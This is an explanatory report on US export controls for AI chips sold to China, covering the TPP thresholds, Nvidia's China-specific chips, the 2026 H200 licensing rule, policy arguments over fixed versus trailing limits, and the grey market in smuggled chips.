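The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800. For example, a chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS wanted to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

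The A100 was two years old by then and only just met both conditions. Its score of 4,992 was 4% above the limit, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The close fit suggests that officials based the conditions on the A100, much as their predecessors had based the supercomputer limit set in 2000 on eight-processor servers.

Testing link speed was reasonable, since a fast chip with slow links should be less useful for training large models. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by changing just one.

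### The A800 and H800

Nvidia made two chips for the Chinese market by slowing the links on existing ones. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that chip designers made such versions by disabling links and, in some later chips, computing cores. The A800 and H800 kept their full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the performance limit. Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence because its links were slower.

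The slower links mattered less than regulators assumed, because developers can arrange the work so that chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that 790,000 A800s and H800s reached China before the next rule. Even if all of them had been the slower A800, they would have equalled about 250,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

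### The October 2023 test

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023. As the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, it dropped link speed from the test and used total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead.

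Total processing performance (TPP), the score used in the 2023 rule, is the 2022 score with a clearer definition. The 2022 rule used the bit length of an operation's longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading would have doubled the A100's score. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication. It also specifies that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' datasheets.

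The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, shows how the formula works. It performs 74 trillion of these multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the numbers are half as long, so the score is the same. The H20 is a cut-down H100 with the same area, 814 square millimetres. Dividing its score of 2,368 by that area gives a density of 2.9.

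| Chip | Release year | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 0.4 | Below |
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 | Above |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.3 | Above |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 0.5 | Below |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 | Above |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 29 | Above |

The B200 row is for the standard version. The slightly faster one scores about 40,000, or 8.3 times the limit.

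### The lower tiers

BIS used performance density to cover small chips that buyers could combine. It also created a lower tier for chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. The table shows what an exporter must do to send a data-centre chip to China.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
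| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |

An exporter who notifies BIS can ship the chips to a non-military buyer if no agency objects within 25 days. The presumption of denial covers Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based there. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that officials confirmed in May 2026 that this part of the 2023 rule was still in force.

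The 4,800 threshold is slightly misleading because the lower tier also covers chips that score less. A data-centre chip that scores 2,400 or more avoids notification only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, almost twice the area of an H100. The restrictions therefore start at 2,400 for a chip made from a single piece of silicon, or at 1,600 if the chip is small.

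The tiers treat old chips and small new ones very differently, as some of Nvidia's less powerful products show.

| Chip | Release year | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 2.5 | None |
| A30 | 2021 | 2,640 | 3.2 | Notification |
| L4 | 2023 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Licence |
| L20 | 2023 | 1,912 | 3.1 | None |
| L2 | 2023 | 1,544 | 5.2 | None |

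The V100 and the L4 have almost the same TPP, but the rules require a licence for the L4 and place no requirement on the V100. The L4 has about a third of the V100's area because its manufacturer used a newer process. Density therefore works partly as a test of age, which exempts chips of the V100's generation. It is harder to justify as a measure of what a buyer can do with a given number of chips, since 1,000 L4s have a slightly lower combined TPP than 1,000 V100s. The stricter treatment of the L4 makes more sense if small, modern chips are cheaper to run in large numbers, as they usually are.

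A chip does not leave the controls as it ages. The score uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, so a six-year-old A100 scores 4,992, the same as when it was new. The rule does not adjust for wear or for how far the chip has fallen behind newer ones.

The L20, L2 and H20 are chips designed for the Chinese market, and each falls just below a limit. The L2's TPP is 56 points below the lower tier's starting point. The L20 has enough TPP for that tier, but its density is 3.1 and the limit is 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is also under 3.2.

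### The H20 and the missing measure of memory

The H20 complied with the 2023 rule but was more useful than its score suggests. It has only 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, versus 3.35 for the H100. Nvidia also left its links at the full 900 gigabytes per second, since the new test did not count link speed.

Memory bandwidth matters because a language model normally has to read all its parameters from memory for each token it produces. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of them 57 times per second and an H100 48 times, so the H20 produces answers for a single user about a fifth faster.

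The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. At about 140 billion operations per token, an H20 can produce at most 2,100 tokens per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and an H100 about 14,000. On these figures, the H100 becomes faster at about 44 simultaneous users. The number is higher for long conversations, because the chip also has to read back each user's earlier text.

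In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials were therefore restricting the two features that the 2023 score did not measure. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and commitments to suppliers.

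Three months later the government reversed course, although the H20's memory speed had not changed. Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the decision by calling the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and by linking the sales to a trade deal with China.

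The licence demand is good evidence that the arithmetic score missed something officials cared about. The reversal is weak evidence about memory, since trade and revenue played a large part in it. But Lutnick's argument that the chip was acceptable because three others were better is inconsistent with a fixed limit, since it makes a chip more acceptable each time Nvidia releases a new one. In its 2026 policy on chips such as the H200, BIS set a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second alongside the TPP limit of 21,000, according to Compute Law Blog.

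### Server processors and gaming cards

A fixed limit also covers more kinds of product as chips improve. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products against the 2023 rule and found that some central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary servers, had already crossed its thresholds. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full licence for China. Another 13 processors, all Intel Xeons for data centres, appeared to need notification.

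BIS probably didn't intend this. Its list of the chip types it meant to control leaves out central processors, although a separate, broader control introduced at the same time names them. Designers have since added circuits to central processors for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI, so that a server can run a model without sending data to and from an AI chip. Alibaba's cloud business advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver moved some of its AI applications to them.

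The Xeons are better examples of ordinary products than the D1, which Tesla designed to train driving software. CSET calculates a processor's speed by multiplying its operations per core per clock cycle, its number of cores and its clock speed. A 64-core Xeon from late 2023 performs 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each cycle and runs all its cores at up to 2.9 billion cycles per second. That gives 380 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 3,000.

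By the same method, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P of 2024 scores about 6,700, well above the main limit. At its guaranteed base speed of 2 billion cycles per second, it scores only 4,200, which is below it. The rule requires the highest theoretical speed, which suggests that the larger figure applies, but CSET found that companies had to make such choices themselves and asked BIS to set a standard.

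BIS planned for gaming cards, whose chips are good at AI for the same reason they are good at graphics. The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, exporters must notify BIS. BIS explained that the exemption would stop the wider controls from gradually covering more of these chips. But the exemption's limit is fixed, and the most powerful gaming cards have passed it.

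Nvidia's top gaming card scored about 2,300 in 2020, 5,300 in 2022 and 6,700 in 2025. For China, the company made slower versions of the last two, the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D, which score about 4,700 and 4,750. So far, the limit affects only the most expensive card in each generation. The next card down, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600, only 15% more than its predecessor. At that pace, cards in this tier would take two more generations to reach the limit.

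The wider reach creates a dilemma for BIS. CSET expects Intel and AMD to respond to controls on processors by disabling the matrix circuits in chips for China, as Nvidia did with its links. Chinese customers might also switch to domestic processors for fear of losing access to American ones, which could hurt Intel because China provided 27% of its revenue in 2023. But if BIS exempted processors, Chinese companies could use them to run trained models and keep their scarce AI chips for training new ones.

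### The distance to the newest chip

When BIS set the TPP limit in 2022, Nvidia's newest chip was the H100, with a TPP 3.3 times the limit. Rubin's TPP is 29 times the limit. A Chinese buyer limited to the H20 is even further behind, since Rubin has 59 times the H20's TPP.

These multiples exaggerate the difference for some work. At 16 bits, Rubin is 27 times as fast as the H20, but its memory bandwidth is only 4.8 times as high. A company that uses H20s to answer a few users at a time may therefore be much closer to the frontier than the scores imply.

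A developer training a model would need about 2.7 million H20s to match the 16-bit speed of 100,000 Rubin chips. At 400 watts each, the H20s alone would draw about 1,080 megawatts, six times as much as the Rubins. Linking that many chips would also waste some of their speed.

### Whether the limit should move

BIS deliberately kept the threshold fixed. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had rejected the earlier "sliding scale" policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead, and BIS described its controls as consistent with his position. By contrast, a policy of selling China chips two generations old would now allow the H100, which has almost seven times the TPP of the H20.

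CSIS argues for a fixed limit because training runs are growing. It says China can already gather enough chips to match an American cluster of 100,000 by combining smuggled, cut-down and domestically made chips. It expects that approach to fail when a single frontier model needs millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030. On this view, the limit only has to make each successive frontier model harder to match, even if some useful chips still reach China.

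But the limit caps each chip's performance, and a country's computing power also depends on how many chips it has. Before the licence requirement interrupted sales, CSIS projected that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and similar chips in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware each year. A fixed limit can keep China further behind the frontier than a moving one would, but it can't stop Chinese AI from improving.

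Domestic production weakens the limit in another way. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would give it a TPP of about 12,500. A limit of 4,800 would be indefensible under the test that Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers if China could get enough of these chips. For now, Huawei's supply is limited. CSIS projected 1.9 million Huawei AI chips over two years, while it expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025. The limit therefore still denies China computing power it could not easily replace, but it will stop doing so if Huawei can make enough chips, even if Nvidia's remain much faster.

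The industry's main objection is lost revenue. SIA (2024), the trade association of American chip companies, told BIS that more than 80% of US chip sales are overseas and that this revenue pays for the research that keeps the companies ahead. The figure covers all chips and all foreign markets, so it greatly overstates what the AI controls put at risk. The loss is also smaller during a shortage, when Nvidia can use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers. The objection is stronger for server processors and gaming cards, where the sales are ordinary commerce and the security benefit of controls is less clear.

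BIS could keep the limit for data-centre AI chips by exempting whole categories of other products, as it did for most gaming cards, and adjusting those exemptions as the products improve. That could avoid a repeat of the 1990s, when officials had to raise the limit for all computers because ordinary ones had improved. BIS has promised to keep reviewing the controls and accepted that their parameters may need re-evaluation, but the 2023 rule sets no date or test for this.

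BIS also asked in 2023 for designs that would make a numerical limit less important. One idea was groups of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly among themselves but hardly at all with anything outside. Such a group could run models and train small ones, and BIS could exempt it from the controls. But the 256-chip limit would also become outdated as chips get faster. At 40% of top speed, 256 A100s perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. The same number of Rubin chips, working in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 1.5 × 10^25, enough to cross the EU's training threshold.

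In November 2026, BIS added another fixed threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for controlled chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 86 Rubins. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between two sites, as it could have done under the 2023 executive order. An operator can still cross the threshold just by upgrading its chips, as it could under that order.

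## The 2026 US rule on selling the older H200 to China

Exporters still need a licence to send China a chip that scores 4,800 or more, but since January 2026 the US government has been willing to grant some. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which scores more than three times the limit but was no longer Nvidia's best chip. The policy is a good test of the idea that a chip becomes safe to sell once its successor ships. However, the Chinese government kept most of the H200s out, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

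### What the January rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials can still refuse any application.

The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit with that chip in mind, much as they set the 2022 limit with the A100 in mind. Older chips such as the H100 also qualify, while the B200 exceeds both limits.

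The new treatment applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial remains for the other countries under a US arms embargo and for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Alibaba might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou, but an application for Singapore would face the presumption of denial.

The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That should stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20. However, the certifications that exporters must provide don't include this condition.

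### The conditions for a licence

An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. The sales also must not divert manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. These requirements are an indirect test of a chip's age, since they are easiest to meet once American buyers have moved on to newer chips. Many buyers had not moved on in 2026 because newer chips were hard to get. Read strictly, the requirements could have blocked most exports for much of the year.

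An independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must confirm the speed, memory and links of the chips in every shipment. It can do this by testing a sample. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement means the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening remote users, and must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military, intelligence and weapons-related users may not have access. A cloud company needs BIS's approval to pass on a model trained on the chips to a user that the licence doesn't name. Most of the information the exporter provides comes from the buyer. BIS plans to check it routinely, but in the 1990s such checks depended on China's permission.

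Finally, the rule caps quantity. For each product, the total computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the exporter can send at most one to China or Macau for every two it has shipped to American customers.

The American total behind this cap never falls as a product ages, because it includes chips that have since broken or been scrapped. It stops growing when American customers stop buying the product. Each product also has its own cap, so an exporter that has used up its allowance of H200s could still apply to sell H100s.

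The 25% payment to the US government is separate from the rule. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for onward shipment, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government charges it on import. The tariff raises money but doesn't make the chip less useful to its buyer.

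### How many H200s match 10,000 B200s

The B200 is the H200's successor. Its advantage depends on the work, as the table shows for the standard version of the B200.

| Measure | H200 | B200 | H200s needed to match 10,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,250 | 22,750 |
| Speed at the lowest precision, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 (8-bit) | 9,000 (4-bit) | 45,500 |
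| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.8 | about 8 | 16,700 |
| Memory capacity, GB | 141 | about 180 | 12,800 |
| Power, watts | 700 | about 1,000 | – |

A buyer needs 12,750 more H200s than B200s to get the same 16-bit performance. The H200s draw about 16 megawatts and the B200s about 10. If servers, network and cooling double both figures, the H200s use 12 megawatts more, which costs about $10 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

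The H200s also need a larger network. If every chip has its own network port, and 64-port switches connect the chips in three layers without a bottleneck, the network needs about five switches for every 64 chips. That means about 780 switches for the B200s and about 1,780 for the H200s. If the network accounts for a tenth of the $50,000 that Latent Space estimated for buying and installing an H100, the extra connections cost about $64 million. That share is an assumption, and real networks vary.

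At $50,000 a chip, the H200 cluster would cost $1.1 billion. The extra network adds about 6% to that, and the extra electricity about 1% a year. The price of the chips matters more than either. A B200 is the better buy for this work if it costs less than about 2.3 times as much as an H200, but a Chinese company can't legally import one.

A larger cluster also uses a smaller share of its top speed, because its chips exchange more data. If the H200s average 35% of their top speed and the B200s 40%, the buyer needs 26,000 H200s, not 22,750, to match 10,000 B200s. Larger clusters are also interrupted more often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, counting all causes and not only chip faults. At that rate, a run on 22,750 chips would stop about every two hours, and a run on 10,000 about every five. Developers of large models already know how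 to handle these nuisances.

### When quantity makes up for age

Using more of the older chips works best for jobs that a company can divide into many independent pieces, such as running many small experiments or serving users, where separate groups of chips can answer different people. For inference, a cluster of 22,750 H200s may even be better than one of 10,000 B200s, because it has 37% more total memory bandwidth.

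Substituting H200s for B200s works less well where power is scarce. With the same electricity, H200s do only 63% as much 16-bit arithmetic as B200s. The gap is much wider for models that run in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200's circuits don't support. Matching the 4-bit performance of 10,000 B200s would take 32 megawatts for the H200 chips alone, more than three times what the B200s use.

Adding chips also helps less when a single user wants a fast answer. An H200 can read a 70-gigabyte model from memory 69 times per second, while a B200 can read it 114 times. An operator can split the model among several H200s to make up the difference, but each added chip helps less because the chips spend more time waiting for one another.

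For most training and inference, the H200's age adds a modest cost that a large company can pay. Getting enough of the chips matters most. A cluster of 100,000 licensed H200s would reach about the speed threshold in the 2023 executive order, even after the release of newer chips such as the B200 and Rubin.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of the sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The reasoning is that developers who use Nvidia chips also build on Nvidia's software, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei.

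That argument depends on Chinese companies being free to choose their chips. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told them that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If companies follow that advice, Chinese chipmakers keep the customers they need to improve, and American chips fill the gap in training, where Chinese products are weaker. The sales might then help China move to its own chips instead of preventing it.

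Revenue is another reason to sell. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to keep measures that would harm the AI chip industry out of the yearly defence bill. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A 25% tariff on those sales would raise $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price.

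BIS expects the conditions to provide more transparency about what companies export. A licensed sale does tell the government who the buyer is, unlike a smuggled one. But the certifications describe the buyer at the time of the application, and the rule does not require regular reports afterwards, even though an H200 may work for many years and change owners more than once.

### The case against selling

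Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren led the opposition in the Senate. They wanted to deny China computing power as a whole, not only the best chips. The comparison of H200s and B200s supports their position, since Chinese developers can use large numbers of older chips for almost any purpose. Warren also warned that Nvidia's interest in profit could override national security, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

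Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win the AI race. Their criticism fits the H200 rule, which keeps the limit of 4,800 but allows licences for a chip with three times that score.

The chips' durability strengthens the objection, because a government can stop issuing licences but can't recall chips it has already allowed to be sold. If H200s last as long as A100s have, those that reached China in 2026 will still be running in 2032. The sales would therefore add to China's computing power long after the comparison with the B200, which made them look safe, is out of date.

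For now, most H200s sold to China add to its total computing power, because Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to meet demand and BIS restricted the use of foreign data centres in November. Opponents of the sales can still overstate their effect, because some buyers might otherwise have bought Huawei chips, rented capacity abroad or turned to smugglers.

### How few chips arrived

Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Two months later, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

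The main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. The Information reported in July that China might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

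The two governments' rules left few places for the chips to go. The United States would license them only for users in China and Macau, and Beijing would not let most of them into the mainland. The chips could go to Hong Kong, because American export rules treat it as part of China. But Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

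Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts. If they had all come under the January rule, the 50% cap would have required Nvidia to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers first.

The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 H200s. Nvidia had also told investors in August to expect no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Tens of thousands of chips are probably in use on the mainland, since Reuters reported that several large internet companies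 had received about 10,000 each.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia or AMD could still apply for new licences.

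Chinese companies have meanwhile ordered weaker chips in much larger numbers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. A limit on each chip's TPP does not limit how many chips a company can order. Three million cards would have the same total TPP as 600,000 H200s if each card scored about 3,200.

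### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon take some authority over these exports from BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks champions, would give lawmakers a role in decisions to export AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". It would also ban sales of the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell family, for a fixed period.

In July, Senate leaders planned to add the bill and two others, on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. The version they chose shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions. Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

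Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill as of 5 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the ban has a good chance of becoming law.

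Unless Congress renewed it, an 18-month ban that began in January 2027 would block Blackwell sales only until mid-2028. By then the B200 would be three and a half to four years old, close to the median age at which recent chips have left the frontier. The ban would not by itself stop sales of the H200, which BIS could go on licensing.

### A fixed line, a trailing line or a cap

The January rule sets fixed numbers, but the argument for selling the H200 was that it was behind newer chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had defended the H20 sales the same way. A government that accepted this reasoning would need a trailing line, a limit that stays a set distance behind the newest chip. The table compares the best Nvidia chip China could buy under different lines, ignoring the separate licence requirement for the H20.

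| Line | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, under the 2023 rule without a licence | H20 (TPP 2,368) | H20 (TPP 2,368) |
| Fixed, at the January 2026 limits with a licence | H200 (15,824) | H200 (15,824) |
| One generation behind the newest on sale | H200 (15,824) | B200 (36,000) |
| At least four years old | A100 (4,992) | H100 (15,824) |

Supporters of the H200 sales rely on the principle that a chip is safe to sell as soon as its successor ships. By that principle, the B200 became safe to sell in November 2026, when Nvidia reported that Rubin systems had shipped. Few of these supporters seem ready to apply the principle to the B200, and Congress is close to banning that chip's sale to China.

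A limit that trails the newest chips keeps American companies competitive abroad, spares officials the repeated arguments of the 1990s over when to raise a fixed limit, and keeps the buyer a roughly constant distance behind. From the A100 to Rubin, Nvidia's top TPP grew about 74% a year, so a buyer two years behind would have chips with about a third of the newest chips' TPP. But the buyer could make up for that by buying three times as many, and the chips on offer would keep improving at the same rate.

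A lag based on release date also produces odd results. A four-year rule would have more than tripled the permitted score during 2026, four years after the H100's release. It would still exclude the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but came out two years later. Basing the lag on performance instead would fix this, though officials would have to decide how to weigh memory against arithmetic speed.

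Another way to adjust the threshold is to tie it to what China can already get, as Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers. Once Huawei can make enough Ascend 910Cs, the threshold would be not far below the H200, whose performance score is only about a quarter higher. Officials would therefore have to track how many chips China can make as well as how fast they are.

A cap on total computing power limits quantity directly. If the United States allowed sales totaling one billion TPP, buyers could take about 63,000 H200s, 28,000 B200s or 7,100 Rubins. Officials would then have less need to decide which generation was old enough to sell.

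But buyers would choose whichever chip the cap undercounts. The same billion points would cover about 422,000 H20s, which have more than five times the total memory bandwidth of the 63,000 H200s. A company that mainly runs models for users would much prefer the H20s. A sound cap would need a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

It would also have to allow for how long chips last. If a government permits sales of one billion TPP a year, the buyer's stock levels off at about three billion when chips work for three years and about six billion when they work for six. A drafter who believed the claim that data-centre chips last one to three years could allow at least twice as much computing power as intended if the chips actually lasted six.

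The 50% cap in the January rule falls short of this design. It applies to each product separately, does not account for how long the chips last, and rises with American purchases. If BIS later raised the performance limits to admit the B200, China could also buy up to half as many B200s as American customers do. A single cap across all products, combined with a fixed performance limit for the most powerful chips, would be stronger. It would still not cover chips that reach China outside the licence system, so its value depends on how large that trade is.

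## China's market in used and smuggled chips

Chips also reach China without a licence and are sold there alongside chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls. Prices in this market rose steeply in 2026, for A100s as well as for the newest Blackwell servers, and in November a new US rule left thousands of Blackwell chips without buyers. The number of chips involved is much less certain than their price.

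### Dealers, brokers and repair shops

Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that reviews computer hardware, spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan in 2025 tracing how controlled chips get from smuggler to user. The resulting video, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), describes brokers who match buyers with suppliers, owner-run trading companies, and academics who were building data centres. One professor had chips that are now under export control and stressed that the purchase had been legal.

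Sending such chips to China without a licence breaks US law, but people inside China treat the trade as an ordinary market. When the reporters asked about it, several people answered with the same idiom, roughly "open one eye, close one eye". Little had changed by November 2026, when *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a buyer in Shenzhen only had to ask the right person.

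The repair shops have the most direct effect on how long chips last. Their technicians salvage working parts from dead circuit boards and have modified some cards to hold more memory than any version Nvidia sells. Gamers Nexus found that the shops were ordinary repair businesses that sometimes worked on controlled chips. They can also do work that Nvidia refuses to do. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) that Nvidia has said it will not service or support B300 systems diverted to China.

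Adding memory to a card can let it hold a larger model but doesn't change its export score, because TPP doesn't count memory. Repair also extends the life of hardware that an American owner might scrap, so a government that used American failure rates to estimate China's stock of chips would probably underestimate it.

Interviews with people willing to talk can show how a market works, but they are a poor guide to its size. Prosecutions give firmer numbers for a few sellers. In August 2025 US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California and accused them of smuggling chips worth tens of millions of dollars. That December the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a larger case. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months.

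At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 3 but less than 1% of the 790,000 A800s and H800s that CSIS estimates China received before the 2023 rule. American prosecutors are also best placed to find sales that start in the United States. But many smuggled servers start with a dealer who buys them legally in another country, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

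### June 2026: the price of an A100 triples

In June 2026 Chinese buyers were paying up to $82,000 for a server of A100s, about three times the earlier price. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, links the rise to the smuggling crackdown and a freeze at customs. Buyers were also using gaming cards for AI.

The table compares these servers with the B300 server, for which 快科技 reported prices that month of more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in China and about $400,000 in the United States. It assumes that every server has eight chips, that the A100s are the 80-gigabyte version, and that a B300 has the same 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth as a standard B200.

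| Server | Price | Dollars per trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits | Dollars per GB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, China, before the rise | about $27,000 | 11 | 1.70 |
| A100, China, June 2026 | up to $82,000 | 33 | 5 |
| B300, United States, June 2026 | about $400,000 | 22 | 6 |
| B300, China, June 2026 | about $1.1 million | 61 | 17 |

For an American company that wanted 16-bit arithmetic, $82,000 was too much to pay for the A100s, because a new B300 server did the same work for a third less per operation. For a Chinese company, the A100s cost roughly half as much per operation as a smuggled B300, even after their price had tripled. Whether the A100s were worth buying depended entirely on what else the company could buy.

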